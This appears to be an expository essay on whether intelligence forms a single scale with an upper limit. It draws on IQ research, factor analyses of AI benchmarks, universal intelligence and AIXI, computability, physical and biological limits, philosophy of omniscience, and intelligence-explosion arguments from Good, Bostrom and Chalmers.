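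A simple case shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose that *n* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The largest share of the variance that a single factor can account for is then

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

If ten tests all have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the single score that best summarises them captures 46 per cent of the variation in results. It would capture 10 per cent if the tests were unrelated and 100 per cent if they were perfectly related. Since about half the variation is left out, two people with the same IQ can easily be good at different things.

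Psychologists disagree about what causes the general factor. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied that the tests might correlate simply because each draws on many small mental processes, some of which they share. On either view, the general factor describes how people differ from each other, and the pattern need not hold between species. Fit people tend to both run and swim faster than unfit people, but dolphins swim much faster than we do and can't run at all. Researchers have also found a general factor in mice, but it only compares mice with other mice.

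### Kelly's objection to the ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for Wired, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He named eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and argued that we have no scientific evidence for ranking them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though we easily beat it at most other things. A calculator beats us only at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that intelligence consists of many types of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

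He also argued from engineering that nobody can optimise everything at once, so specialists will outperform a mind built to do everything. He expected machines to exceed us in many ways, but predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better".

This prediction undermines Kelly's conclusion. If we understand what it would mean for one entity to do everything better than we do, then "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, and he is only predicting that nothing will ever fit it.

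The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to Kelly differently. It grants that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem, but argues that most of these problems don't matter. If we are worried about AI, we should compare only the skills that help an agent predict and influence the world. A machine could beat us at all of those and still be worse than a squirrel at finding acorns. This seems right, though the post admits that we don't know very well which skills to include.

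The post also questions whether improving one mental ability must damage another, since people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could exist even if each brain faces trade-offs. Similarly, houses with large kitchens tend to have large bedrooms because some houses are bigger than others, but an architect with a fixed floor area still has to take space from the bedrooms to enlarge the kitchen. The example also counts against Kelly, though, because the architect could build a bigger house. The post points out that energy and the width of the birth canal limit the human brain, and neither limits a computer in the same way.

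### Comparing minds without a single scale

Suppose that three minds attempt three tasks, each marked out of 10.

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 9 |

A beats B on every task, so we can say that A *dominates* B without deciding which tasks matter most. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C is better at tasks 1 and 3 but much worse at task 2. If we add up the marks, A wins by 24 to 21. If we mark task 1 out of 100 instead of 10, C wins by 111 to 105, even though nobody has performed differently. C wins whenever task 2 counts for less than a sixth of the total. People who care about different things can therefore rank A and C differently without being mistaken, but they will all put A above B.

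Dominance requires only that minds can be ranked on each task, so it gives "surpassed" a clear meaning even if intelligence has no single scale. But dominance becomes rare as the list of tasks grows. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, one of two minds would dominate the other a quarter of the time on three tasks and only once in 512 times on ten. A strong general factor makes dominance more common, but a single task on which the other mind does better is enough to prevent it. For example, humans don't dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering where acorns are buried.

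Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a shorter list for comparing AI with people, which divides human thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what percentage of the people the system beats at each faculty. A system could then be described without an overall score, for example as above the median on all ten faculties or in the top one per cent on all ten.

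Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system may beat different people at memory than at reasoning. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be below the median on all ten, and only those people would be certain to score lower than the system on every faculty. Since human abilities do correlate, the real share would be higher, but still well below half. The problem of weights also arises within each faculty, because someone has to decide how to combine many memory tasks into one score.

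### Is there a general factor in AI?

Several researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor in 2024, although an earlier analysis of 29 models had found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor, as did *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested creativity in six fields, including storytelling.

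| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Variance due to one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical human studies | people | various | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative fields | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

On these figures, AI models fit a single scale better than people do, which is why indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can summarise many benchmarks in one number. But part of the result comes from the choice of models. If we tested children aged 4 to 16 on vocabulary and arithmetic and measured their feet, one factor would account for most of the variance, because all three increase with age. AI models similarly improve at everything each year. When Krakauer removed this trend, the factor's share of the variance fell from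 90 to 77 per cent. He adds that models learn from much the same text and that developers work to improve the models' scores on benchmarks they already know about, neither of which is true of a random sample of people.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among those released in the following six months. But each group contained only seven models, so the fall could easily be due to which models happened to be included.

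Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is weaker still. After subtracting the general factor, he found that most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and inferred that when models gain in one ability, they lose in another. But the subtraction itself produces much of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to his factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. What remains must add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. Five sets of scores treated this way will have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

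A general factor among models would not by itself put models and people on the same scale. For that, questions that are harder for people should also be harder for models, as the Rasch model assumes. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with 11 people on two tests. One involved searching boxes for hidden tokens, and the other involved working out a changing rule for sorting cards. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the most trouble with largely the same versions of these tests that people found hard. The other eight models did not show this pattern, and some did relatively well on versions where people did badly. The sample of people was small, but the result suggests that a single scale of difficulty suits only some models.

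### Uneven abilities

Researchers often call AI ability "jagged" because a model can succeed at very hard tasks and fail at ones that look easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that these failures are hard to foresee, since a small change in the wording of a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the test with hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one version when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also received a written description that added no information. People averaged at least 0.88 from pictures alone, even though they had to remember their earlier moves and the models could look theirs up.

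*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that models learn from what people write and do, so they poorly acquire some brain functions that are hard to infer from behaviour. This might explain why *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that nearly all systems were strongest in areas such as language and factual memory and weakest in areas such as planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. If systems share the same uneven profile and differ mainly in overall level, we can rank them fairly easily, but comparing any of them with a person is much harder.

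The unevenness has been shrinking in at least some areas. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave six Gemini models harder versions of the IQ tasks, with number sequences of up to 1,600 items, compared with a maximum of nine in the human test. The oldest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 46 per cent of algebra problems posed in words and 31 per cent of similar problems posed in pictures. The newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 97 per cent of each. It also solved every memory task, but only 80 per cent of the tasks that required completing a visual pattern or spotting what was missing from a picture.

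Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that making models larger may not be enough to overcome their weakness with images. Their results support this only modestly, because the oldest model scored 53 per cent at spotting missing details, and the gap in algebra disappeared. A model can become better than people at every task on a list and still have uneven abilities.

### Rating the questions instead of the minds

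An IQ score depends on who else took the test, and so does a general factor. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid this by rating questions by what they demand, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). The team included José Hernández-Orallo, who has long argued for measuring people, animals and machines in the same terms. They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". For example, a puzzle about a false belief might be level 4 for social understanding and level 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

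A model's ability on one of these scales is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, leaving out questions that demand more than that level in some other respect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and this figure would stay the same if no other model existed. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. They compared its predictions for questions that a model had answered correctly with those for questions that it had not. The program gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success in about 84 per cent of pairs, or 75 per cent for benchmarks it had not seen before, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

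This method produces 18 scales instead of one, and it is doubtful whether a level means the same on each. Zhou and colleagues intended a question at level *l* to be one that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer, so each extra level should divide the number of people who succeed by ten. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against human test results, using language models to estimate how the whole world's population would have done. They found that an extra level divided the number by about 32 for volume of work and about 5 for knowledge, but barely reduced it for comprehension. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a model's reaching level 4 is more impressive for knowledge than for comprehension.

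### Can the rubrics go past human success?

Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and proposed a further rubric running from 5 to "10 or above". By their rule, about eight people alive could answer a question at level 10, and fewer than one at level 11. Rarity among people can't define levels from 11 up, just as it can't define an IQ of 1,000. Those levels would have to be defined by the descriptions in the rubrics.

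Romero and colleagues defend the use of humanity as a reference point by comparing it with measuring in feet. We can take the length of an average human foot as our unit and measure other things with it. The comparison works for length because we can lay a foot-long ruler end to end a thousand times to define a length far greater than any foot. The nearest equivalent for questions is to join many easy ones and require every answer to be right. Ten additions are harder to get right than one, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, they don't require more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues therefore give volume a separate scale, based on how long a fully competent person would need. That scale extends past anything humans can do, since a task that would take 10,000 years is still well defined.

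It is much less clear how to extend the others. The levels for knowledge correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study, and no further stage of education defines the next one. For reasoning, we could count the steps in the shortest solution, but only if we have a solution. Fermat's last theorem says that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for all higher powers. A child can understand the statement about cubes. In 1900, mathematicians knew that nobody had solved the general problem in more than 250 years, but they couldn't tell whether it needed one clever trick or a new branch of mathematics. They found out only when Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, using methods that nobody had in 1900.

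## Does the scale of intelligence have a top?

If the scale of intelligence has no top, then for any mind, human or not, a more intelligent one is possible. We learn little about people by calling human intelligence limited in that sense, because every possible mind is limited in the same way.

We can learn much more from the size of the gap between people and the best possible mind than from its existence. Suppose people can solve 40 per cent of a large set of problems. We learn little about people from hearing that another mind could solve more. They are close to the limit if the best possible mind could solve only 41 per cent, but far from it if that mind could solve 99 per cent.

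A scale without a highest point can still have a ceiling. In the series 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, a higher score follows every score, but none reaches 1. If minds were scored this way, some possible minds would score higher than a mind at 0.99, but by less than 0.01.

### Scales that only look endless

Whether a scale seems endless can depend on the units. In a discussion of how far AI might improve, Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares two measures of reliability, the percentage of tasks completed without a mistake and the average number of tasks per mistake. A program that makes one mistake in every 100 tasks is 99 per cent reliable, and one that makes one mistake in a million is 99.9999 per cent reliable. As a program improves, the number of tasks per mistake grows without end, while the percentage approaches 100. Both measures describe the same improvement,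 so the fact that a measure can rise for ever doesn't show that the ability it measures can.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning and thinks it has a limit. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. A simple case supports him. To identify one of 1,024 equally likely rules from yes-or-no answers, any learner needs at least ten answers on average. Someone who averages 11 can improve by at most one answer, however clever other minds may be.

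Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but calls the post "mostly wrong". Even if Chollet is right about the limit, comparing intelligence to the roundness of a ball doesn't establish how close humans already are to it. A learner who needs 1,000 answers to identify the rule is also below the limit, and could improve a great deal.

### A formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt to define the top of the scale comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They turned their verbal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

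Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess against a particular opponent would be one.
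- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen general-purpose computer, called the *reference machine*.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

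Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth, which examiners would mark wrong. The unequal weights also keep the no-free-lunch theorem from applying, since it assumes that all problems count equally.

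Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. The scale has a top, but Legg and Hutter could not say how far below it a person would score. They pointed out that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, and wondered whether people would do well compared with some learning programs.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Without weights, we could compare agents only by dominance, and no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing, for any two agents that behave differently, an environment that rewards one agent's choice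 and punishes the other's.

### AIXI, the agent at the top

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. Before each action, AIXI weights every computable environment by how simple it is and how well it predicts what has happened so far. It then calculates the rewards that every possible course of action would bring in each environment, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

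No computer can run AIXI, partly because no program can work out K for every environment. But Leike and Hutter point out that a program could get close to AIXI's score by storing its first thousand or first million actions in a table and copying them. A longer table brings the score closer to AIXI's, but for agents with no fixed lifespan, no program equals it. So the scale has a top if we include AIXI. If we include only agents that a computer could run, it has no top, because their scores can get closer and closer to a limit without reaching it, like the series that approaches 1.

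Even AIXI falls short of what people imagine an unlimited mind to be. It can't get a perfect score of 1, because in some environments no agent can get any reward. It also starts with no knowledge of the particular world it is in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that you would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would have to learn about roads from scratch, while Google's self-driving system already has a good deal of information about them.

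Legg and Hutter give an example in which the more intelligent choice is fatal. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note if you answer "yes" and keeps it if you answer "no". After twelve notes, any intelligent player will have settled on "yes", but the man plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. A mind at the top of this scale makes the best use of its evidence, but a less intelligent one can still do better on a given occasion.

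### The same agents in a different order

Universal intelligence also depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest descriptions on one machine are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. If the second description takes three bits on another machine, the weights there are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8.

| | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Reward for agent A | Reward for agent B |
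| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Environment 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Environment 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.5375, so B is more intelligent. A scores higher on machine 2, by 0.5 to 0.425, although both agents behave the same way on each machine.

Switching from one reference machine to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a program that imitates the other. But even a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter knew that a new machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

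Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They imagined an environment in which one first action brings the full reward forever and every other first action brings nothing. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, every agent that begins with the right action scores more than 0.999, and every other agent scores less than 0.001. AIXI, as built for an ordinary machine, scores close to the bottom if we choose the environment so that its first action is wrong. Leike and Hutter also proved that we can put any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, as close to the top of the scale as we like by choosing a suitable reference machine. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

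These reference machines are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter themselves say, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. We could insist on a machine that is easy to imitate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that we would then have to choose the standard machine. Every reference machine sets a ceiling, but the choice of machine affects which minds come near it, and so how limited people are by comparison.

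### A problem that no computer can solve

Some limits apply to every computer. Some programs stop, and others run for ever. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Running it can't show that it will never stop, because it might still stop later. The *halting problem* is to write a tester that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

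An argument that goes back to Turing's 1936 work shows that nobody can write one. Suppose a tester never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives no answer.

1. We write a program called Contrary. Given the text of any program, it uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop if we gave it its own text as input.
2. If the tester's answer is "it stops", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "it runs for ever", Contrary stops.
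3. We give Contrary its own text. Whichever answer the tester gives about this case will be wrong, because Contrary does the opposite.
4. Since the tester never gives a wrong answer, it gives none, and Contrary runs for ever without getting one.

We now know that Contrary runs for ever in this case, which the tester can't determine. Adding this fact to the tester gives a better one, which dominates the original because it answers all the same questions and one more. We can then write a new Contrary for the improved tester, and so on. This proves that testers form an open scale. It also shows how small the step from one mind to a higher one can be, because each new tester answers only one more question than the last.

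A program could also work out what Contrary does if it assumed, as we did, that the tester is never wrong, so our working it out doesn't show that people are better at this than computers. Quantum computers have the same limit because, as Legg and Hutter note, they can compute some things faster than ordinary computers but can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute eventually. Even an imaginary device that solved the halting problem for ordinary computers couldn't solve it for devices like itself. If human thought is a kind of computation, people have this limit, but so will any machine we build.

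### The physics of fast thinking

AIXI has unlimited time and memory, which no real mind has. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) rejects "universal intelligence" for this reason and defines intelligence only for agents that could physically exist. Such agents have finite memory, process information at a finite rate and receive it through channels of finite capacity. Physicists have calculated some of these limits.

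The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits every second. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers could in principle avoid this heat by using only steps that can be undone, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

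Speed also has a limit. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann argued from quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 10^50 bits per second. Lloyd notes that critics found mistakes in this reasoning, but gets a similar figure from a later theorem. Under that theorem, a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), so a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors would not increase the total. If the computer filled one litre, it could store about 10^31 bits, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026).

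*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for a speed limit lower than Lloyd's, by a factor of about a thousand if the operations run in parallel and a billion if they run one after another. All of these limits are far above the speed of the human brain. Estimates of that speed vary widely, but a common one is 10^15 operations per second, and Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10^35 times higher.

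We can infer much less about intelligence from that number than it seems, because the gap between a brain and a computer at Lloyd's limit depends on the task. In the search for a group of stones that weighs exactly one tonne, each extra stone doubles the work, so a computer at the limit that used the same method as a brain could deal with only about 119 more stones in the same time. On a task where the work grows in proportion to the number of stones, it could deal with 5 × 10^35 times as many.

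Ord lists several limits that could stop a mind from improving long before the laws of physics do. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and so may the best possible neural network. Our solar system also has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars to power a mind.

Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still need experiments to learn about the world, and it could still lose a game from a bad position. For example, in one game two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 20, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A child who moves second can always win, however intelligent the other player is, by taking enough stones to bring each round's total to four.

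Chaotic systems such as the weather are also hard for any mind to predict. If forecast errors double every two days, a forecaster would need measurements about 1,000 times as precise to predict the weather 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy. A better mind might make better instruments, but it couldn't get the missing information by thinking harder.

### Why brains can't simply grow

The limits on brains are much lower than those on matter in general. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the human brain accounts for 2 per cent of our weight but 20 per cent of the energy we use at rest. Evolution could make it bigger, but signals would have further to travel. Thicker axons (the fibres that connect nerve cells) would carry the signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

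Evolution could instead make the cells smaller and pack them more closely. Primate brains are already densely packed. A human brain fits about 100 billion nerve cells into 1.4 kilograms, whereas a rodent with that many would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. But smaller cells have thinner axons, and thin axons are unreliable. Axons carry signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, which heat sometimes opens at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

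Laughlin thinks each improvement to a brain probably takes more resources and achieves less than the last, and he doubts that there is a hard limit like the speed of light. His results help to explain why evolution has not produced much cleverer people, but they apply only to minds made of nerve cells. Evolution can also only modify existing parts, whereas an engineer can start again with different ones.

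James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that evolution can't produce anything cleverer than us on any planet. Once a species has language, he says, culture takes over from kinship in holding its groups together, and natural selection no longer favours greater intelligence. He infers that intelligent aliens will have an average IQ of about 100. His argument is not convincing, because culture can redirect natural selection without ending it, as it did when some peoples took up dairying and then evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Even if selection for intelligence did stop when a species developed culture, different species might have reached different levels by then. The argument also covers only minds that evolve naturally, so it sets no limit for machines.

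### McGinn on the limits of reality

Unlike the limits so far, which come from computation, physics or biology, the limit McGinn argues for would hold for any mind, whatever it was made of. He says that reality is limited and that it makes no sense to suppose an intelligence could go beyond it, so intelligence must be limited too. On this view, a mind that had grasped the whole truth could not become more intelligent, because it would have nothing left to understand.

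He compares reality to checkers, where "once you know the rules there is nowhere else to go". He thinks that nobody will ever be vastly better at checkers than we are, and that the same is true of logic. The aliens in *Star Trek*, for example, could not have a far superior grasp of the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q".

The comparison with checkers is partly right. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no opponent, however intelligent, could beat a perfect player. But the proof took computers 18 years of intermittent work, even though the rules were already known. A game can have a maximum level of play that is still well above the level of its human players.

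Logic and arithmetic provide a stronger objection to McGinn. A student can learn the basic rules of logic in a term, but no program can determine, for every argument, whether the conclusion follows from the premises by those rules. If one could, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent list of axioms that a computer could write out is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. So a mathematician who keeps deriving theorems from such a list will never finish the subject. McGinn simply asserts that reality "must be exhaustible", and at least this part of it seems not to be.

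His more cautious version says that only some parts of reality are exhaustible. That is surely true of noughts and crosses, and perhaps of the rules of elementary logic. But a mind can reach the limit in noughts and crosses without being near any limit in mathematics, so the cautious version doesn't show that intelligence as a whole has a top.

McGinn's argument also equates intelligence with the amount a mind knows, yet he says himself that we are no more intelligent than Plato and Aristotle, despite knowing far more. If knowledge can grow that much while intelligence stays the same, we can't infer that intelligence stops growing when there is nothing left to know. Two minds might both learn everything about chemistry, one in a week and the other in a thousand years. The faster one would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, and by Gottfredson's, which includes learning quickly.

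His estimate that people are nine tenths of the way to the limit needs separate support. He bases it on the progress of science, and thinks the big discoveries are mostly behind us. Yet earlier in the same essay he says we are no doubt far from grasping the whole truth. To know what fraction of the truth we have, we would also need to know how much is missing, and we can't learn that from a list of past discoveries.

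### Could any mind know everything?

McGinn remarks that nobody could be more intelligent than God. A being who knows everything might seem to be the obvious standard for anyone who calls human intelligence limited. The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, argues that no such being is possible, because there is no set of all truths for it to know. His argument, which he first published in 1984, goes like this:

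1. Suppose that a set T contains every truth.
2. Consider all the subsets of T, which are the collections we can make from its members. If T had only three members, it would have eight subsets, counting the empty one and T itself.
3. For each subset, there is a separate truth. Pick any member of T, and it is either true that this member belongs to the subset or true that it does not.
4. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members.
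5. There are therefore more truths than T has members, so T does not contain every truth after all.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga debated this with Grim in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993). Plantinga agreed that there is probably no set of all truths, but denied that an omniscient being needs one. We can say that every proposition is either true or not true without gathering all propositions into a set, and we can likewise say that a being knows every true one. Mathematicians similarly prove theorems about all sets, though their standard theory contains no set of all sets.

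Grim replied that he could restate the argument in terms of properties and relations, without mentioning sets. Plantinga rejected one of the premises this version requires, that a certain complicated property exists. He was surer that every proposition is true or not true than he was of that premise. He also pointed out that if Grim were right, we couldn't even say that everything is identical with itself, so the difficulty isn't specific to knowledge.

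Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, objects to counting truths at all. If we divide a cup of water in half, each half is still water, and the idea of water doesn't determine how many "waters" the cup contains. Catterson thinks truth is like this too. If so, it makes no sense to say that there are more truths than members of T, and Grim's argument fails because it relies on that claim.

Grim has at least shown that "knows everything" is much harder to make precise than it looks. But he hasn't shown that it is incoherent, because Plantinga's reply seems reasonable and rejecting it has serious drawbacks. Grim limits his conclusion to "any logic we have", and to adopt the new logics he has explored, we would have to give up principles such as the one that every statement is either true or false.

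Another of his puzzles, which is easier to apply to ordinary minds, concerns the sentence "Anna does not believe this sentence." If Anna believes it, she believes something false. If she doesn't, the sentence is true and she has missed a truth that her friends can believe. Many logicians think such sentences are defective and express no truth. But if they do express truths, then for every mind there is a truth that it must miss and others can know. This would be a limit in the strict sense, but it would have no bearing on how intelligent anyone is.

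A higher intelligence is enough to give "surpassed" a meaning, even if Grim is right that an unlimited one is impossible. In the same way, 7 is less than 12 although there is no largest number. Defenders of the standard argument might reply that if an unlimited mind is impossible, "limited" has nothing to contrast with and so has no content. But their argument requires only a higher *or* an unlimited intelligence, so a higher one would suffice.

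## How do AI forecasters use a scale of intelligence?

Many forecasters expect engineers to build a mind more intelligent than ours, perhaps within a few years. If engineers succeed, the standard argument's premise that nobody has specified a higher intelligence will no longer hold. But forecasters usually also predict how far above us such a machine will be or how soon it will get there, and for that they need a scale that does more than rank minds.

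### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good made the best-known early forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

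Good's definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because the machine only has to do better than every human at each activity. An intelligence explosion depends only on how good machines are at one activity, designing machines. But the improvements also have to be large enough, since each machine in a series can be only slightly better than the last, as with the halting-problem testers.

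Good also guessed how far ultraintelligence is from human intelligence. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no evidence for this figure, and he was assuming that ordinary and far superhuman intelligence are close together when the distance is measured in money.

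The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. In a review, Brundage (2015) describes Bostrom's superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. The word "virtually" lets a machine qualify even if it doesn't exceed humans in a few areas. "Vastly" is harder to interpret, because it refers to a distance and the definition gives no unit for it. Bostrom also needs a unit when he discusses how fast a machine might improve. He treats the rate at which its intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, but a rate of growth has no definite value until we know which increases are equal.

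*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises placing minds on a single line of intelligence. It quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described "narrow" AI as doing a specific task at human levels or better. Narrow AI is still usually placed below people on the line because it can do so few things. The line therefore mixes how well a system performs with how many tasks it can do.

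### Chalmers's steps

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a machine AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls it AI++ if it is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. We only need a ranking to identify AI+. AI++ involves comparing two distances, which takes an interval scale. The argument goes roughly as follows:

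1. People will create a machine that is more intelligent than they are by some amount, δ (the Greek letter delta).
2. A machine that is more intelligent than its maker by δ can create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
3. Enough steps of this size add up to AI++.
4. So there will be AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a ban stops the process.

This can work even if the scale has an upper limit. Chalmers suggests that a hundred steps or so might be enough, so the limit would matter only if it came before then.

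The argument depends mostly on step 2. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as its human designers. But if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21 per cent, however many machines are built. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks gains are more likely to grow than to shrink.

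Chalmers also admits that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and so on. If we replace each score *x* with 1 − 1/*x*, the same machines score 0.9900, 0.9909 and 0.9917, and none ever reaches 1. The order is the same, but on this measure there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers responds that we should consider only measures that agree with our intuitive idea of intelligence. That seems fair, but it means the argument needs more than a ranking in which each machine is more intelligent than the last. We also have to judge by intuition which steps are equal, and our intuitions about this are vague.

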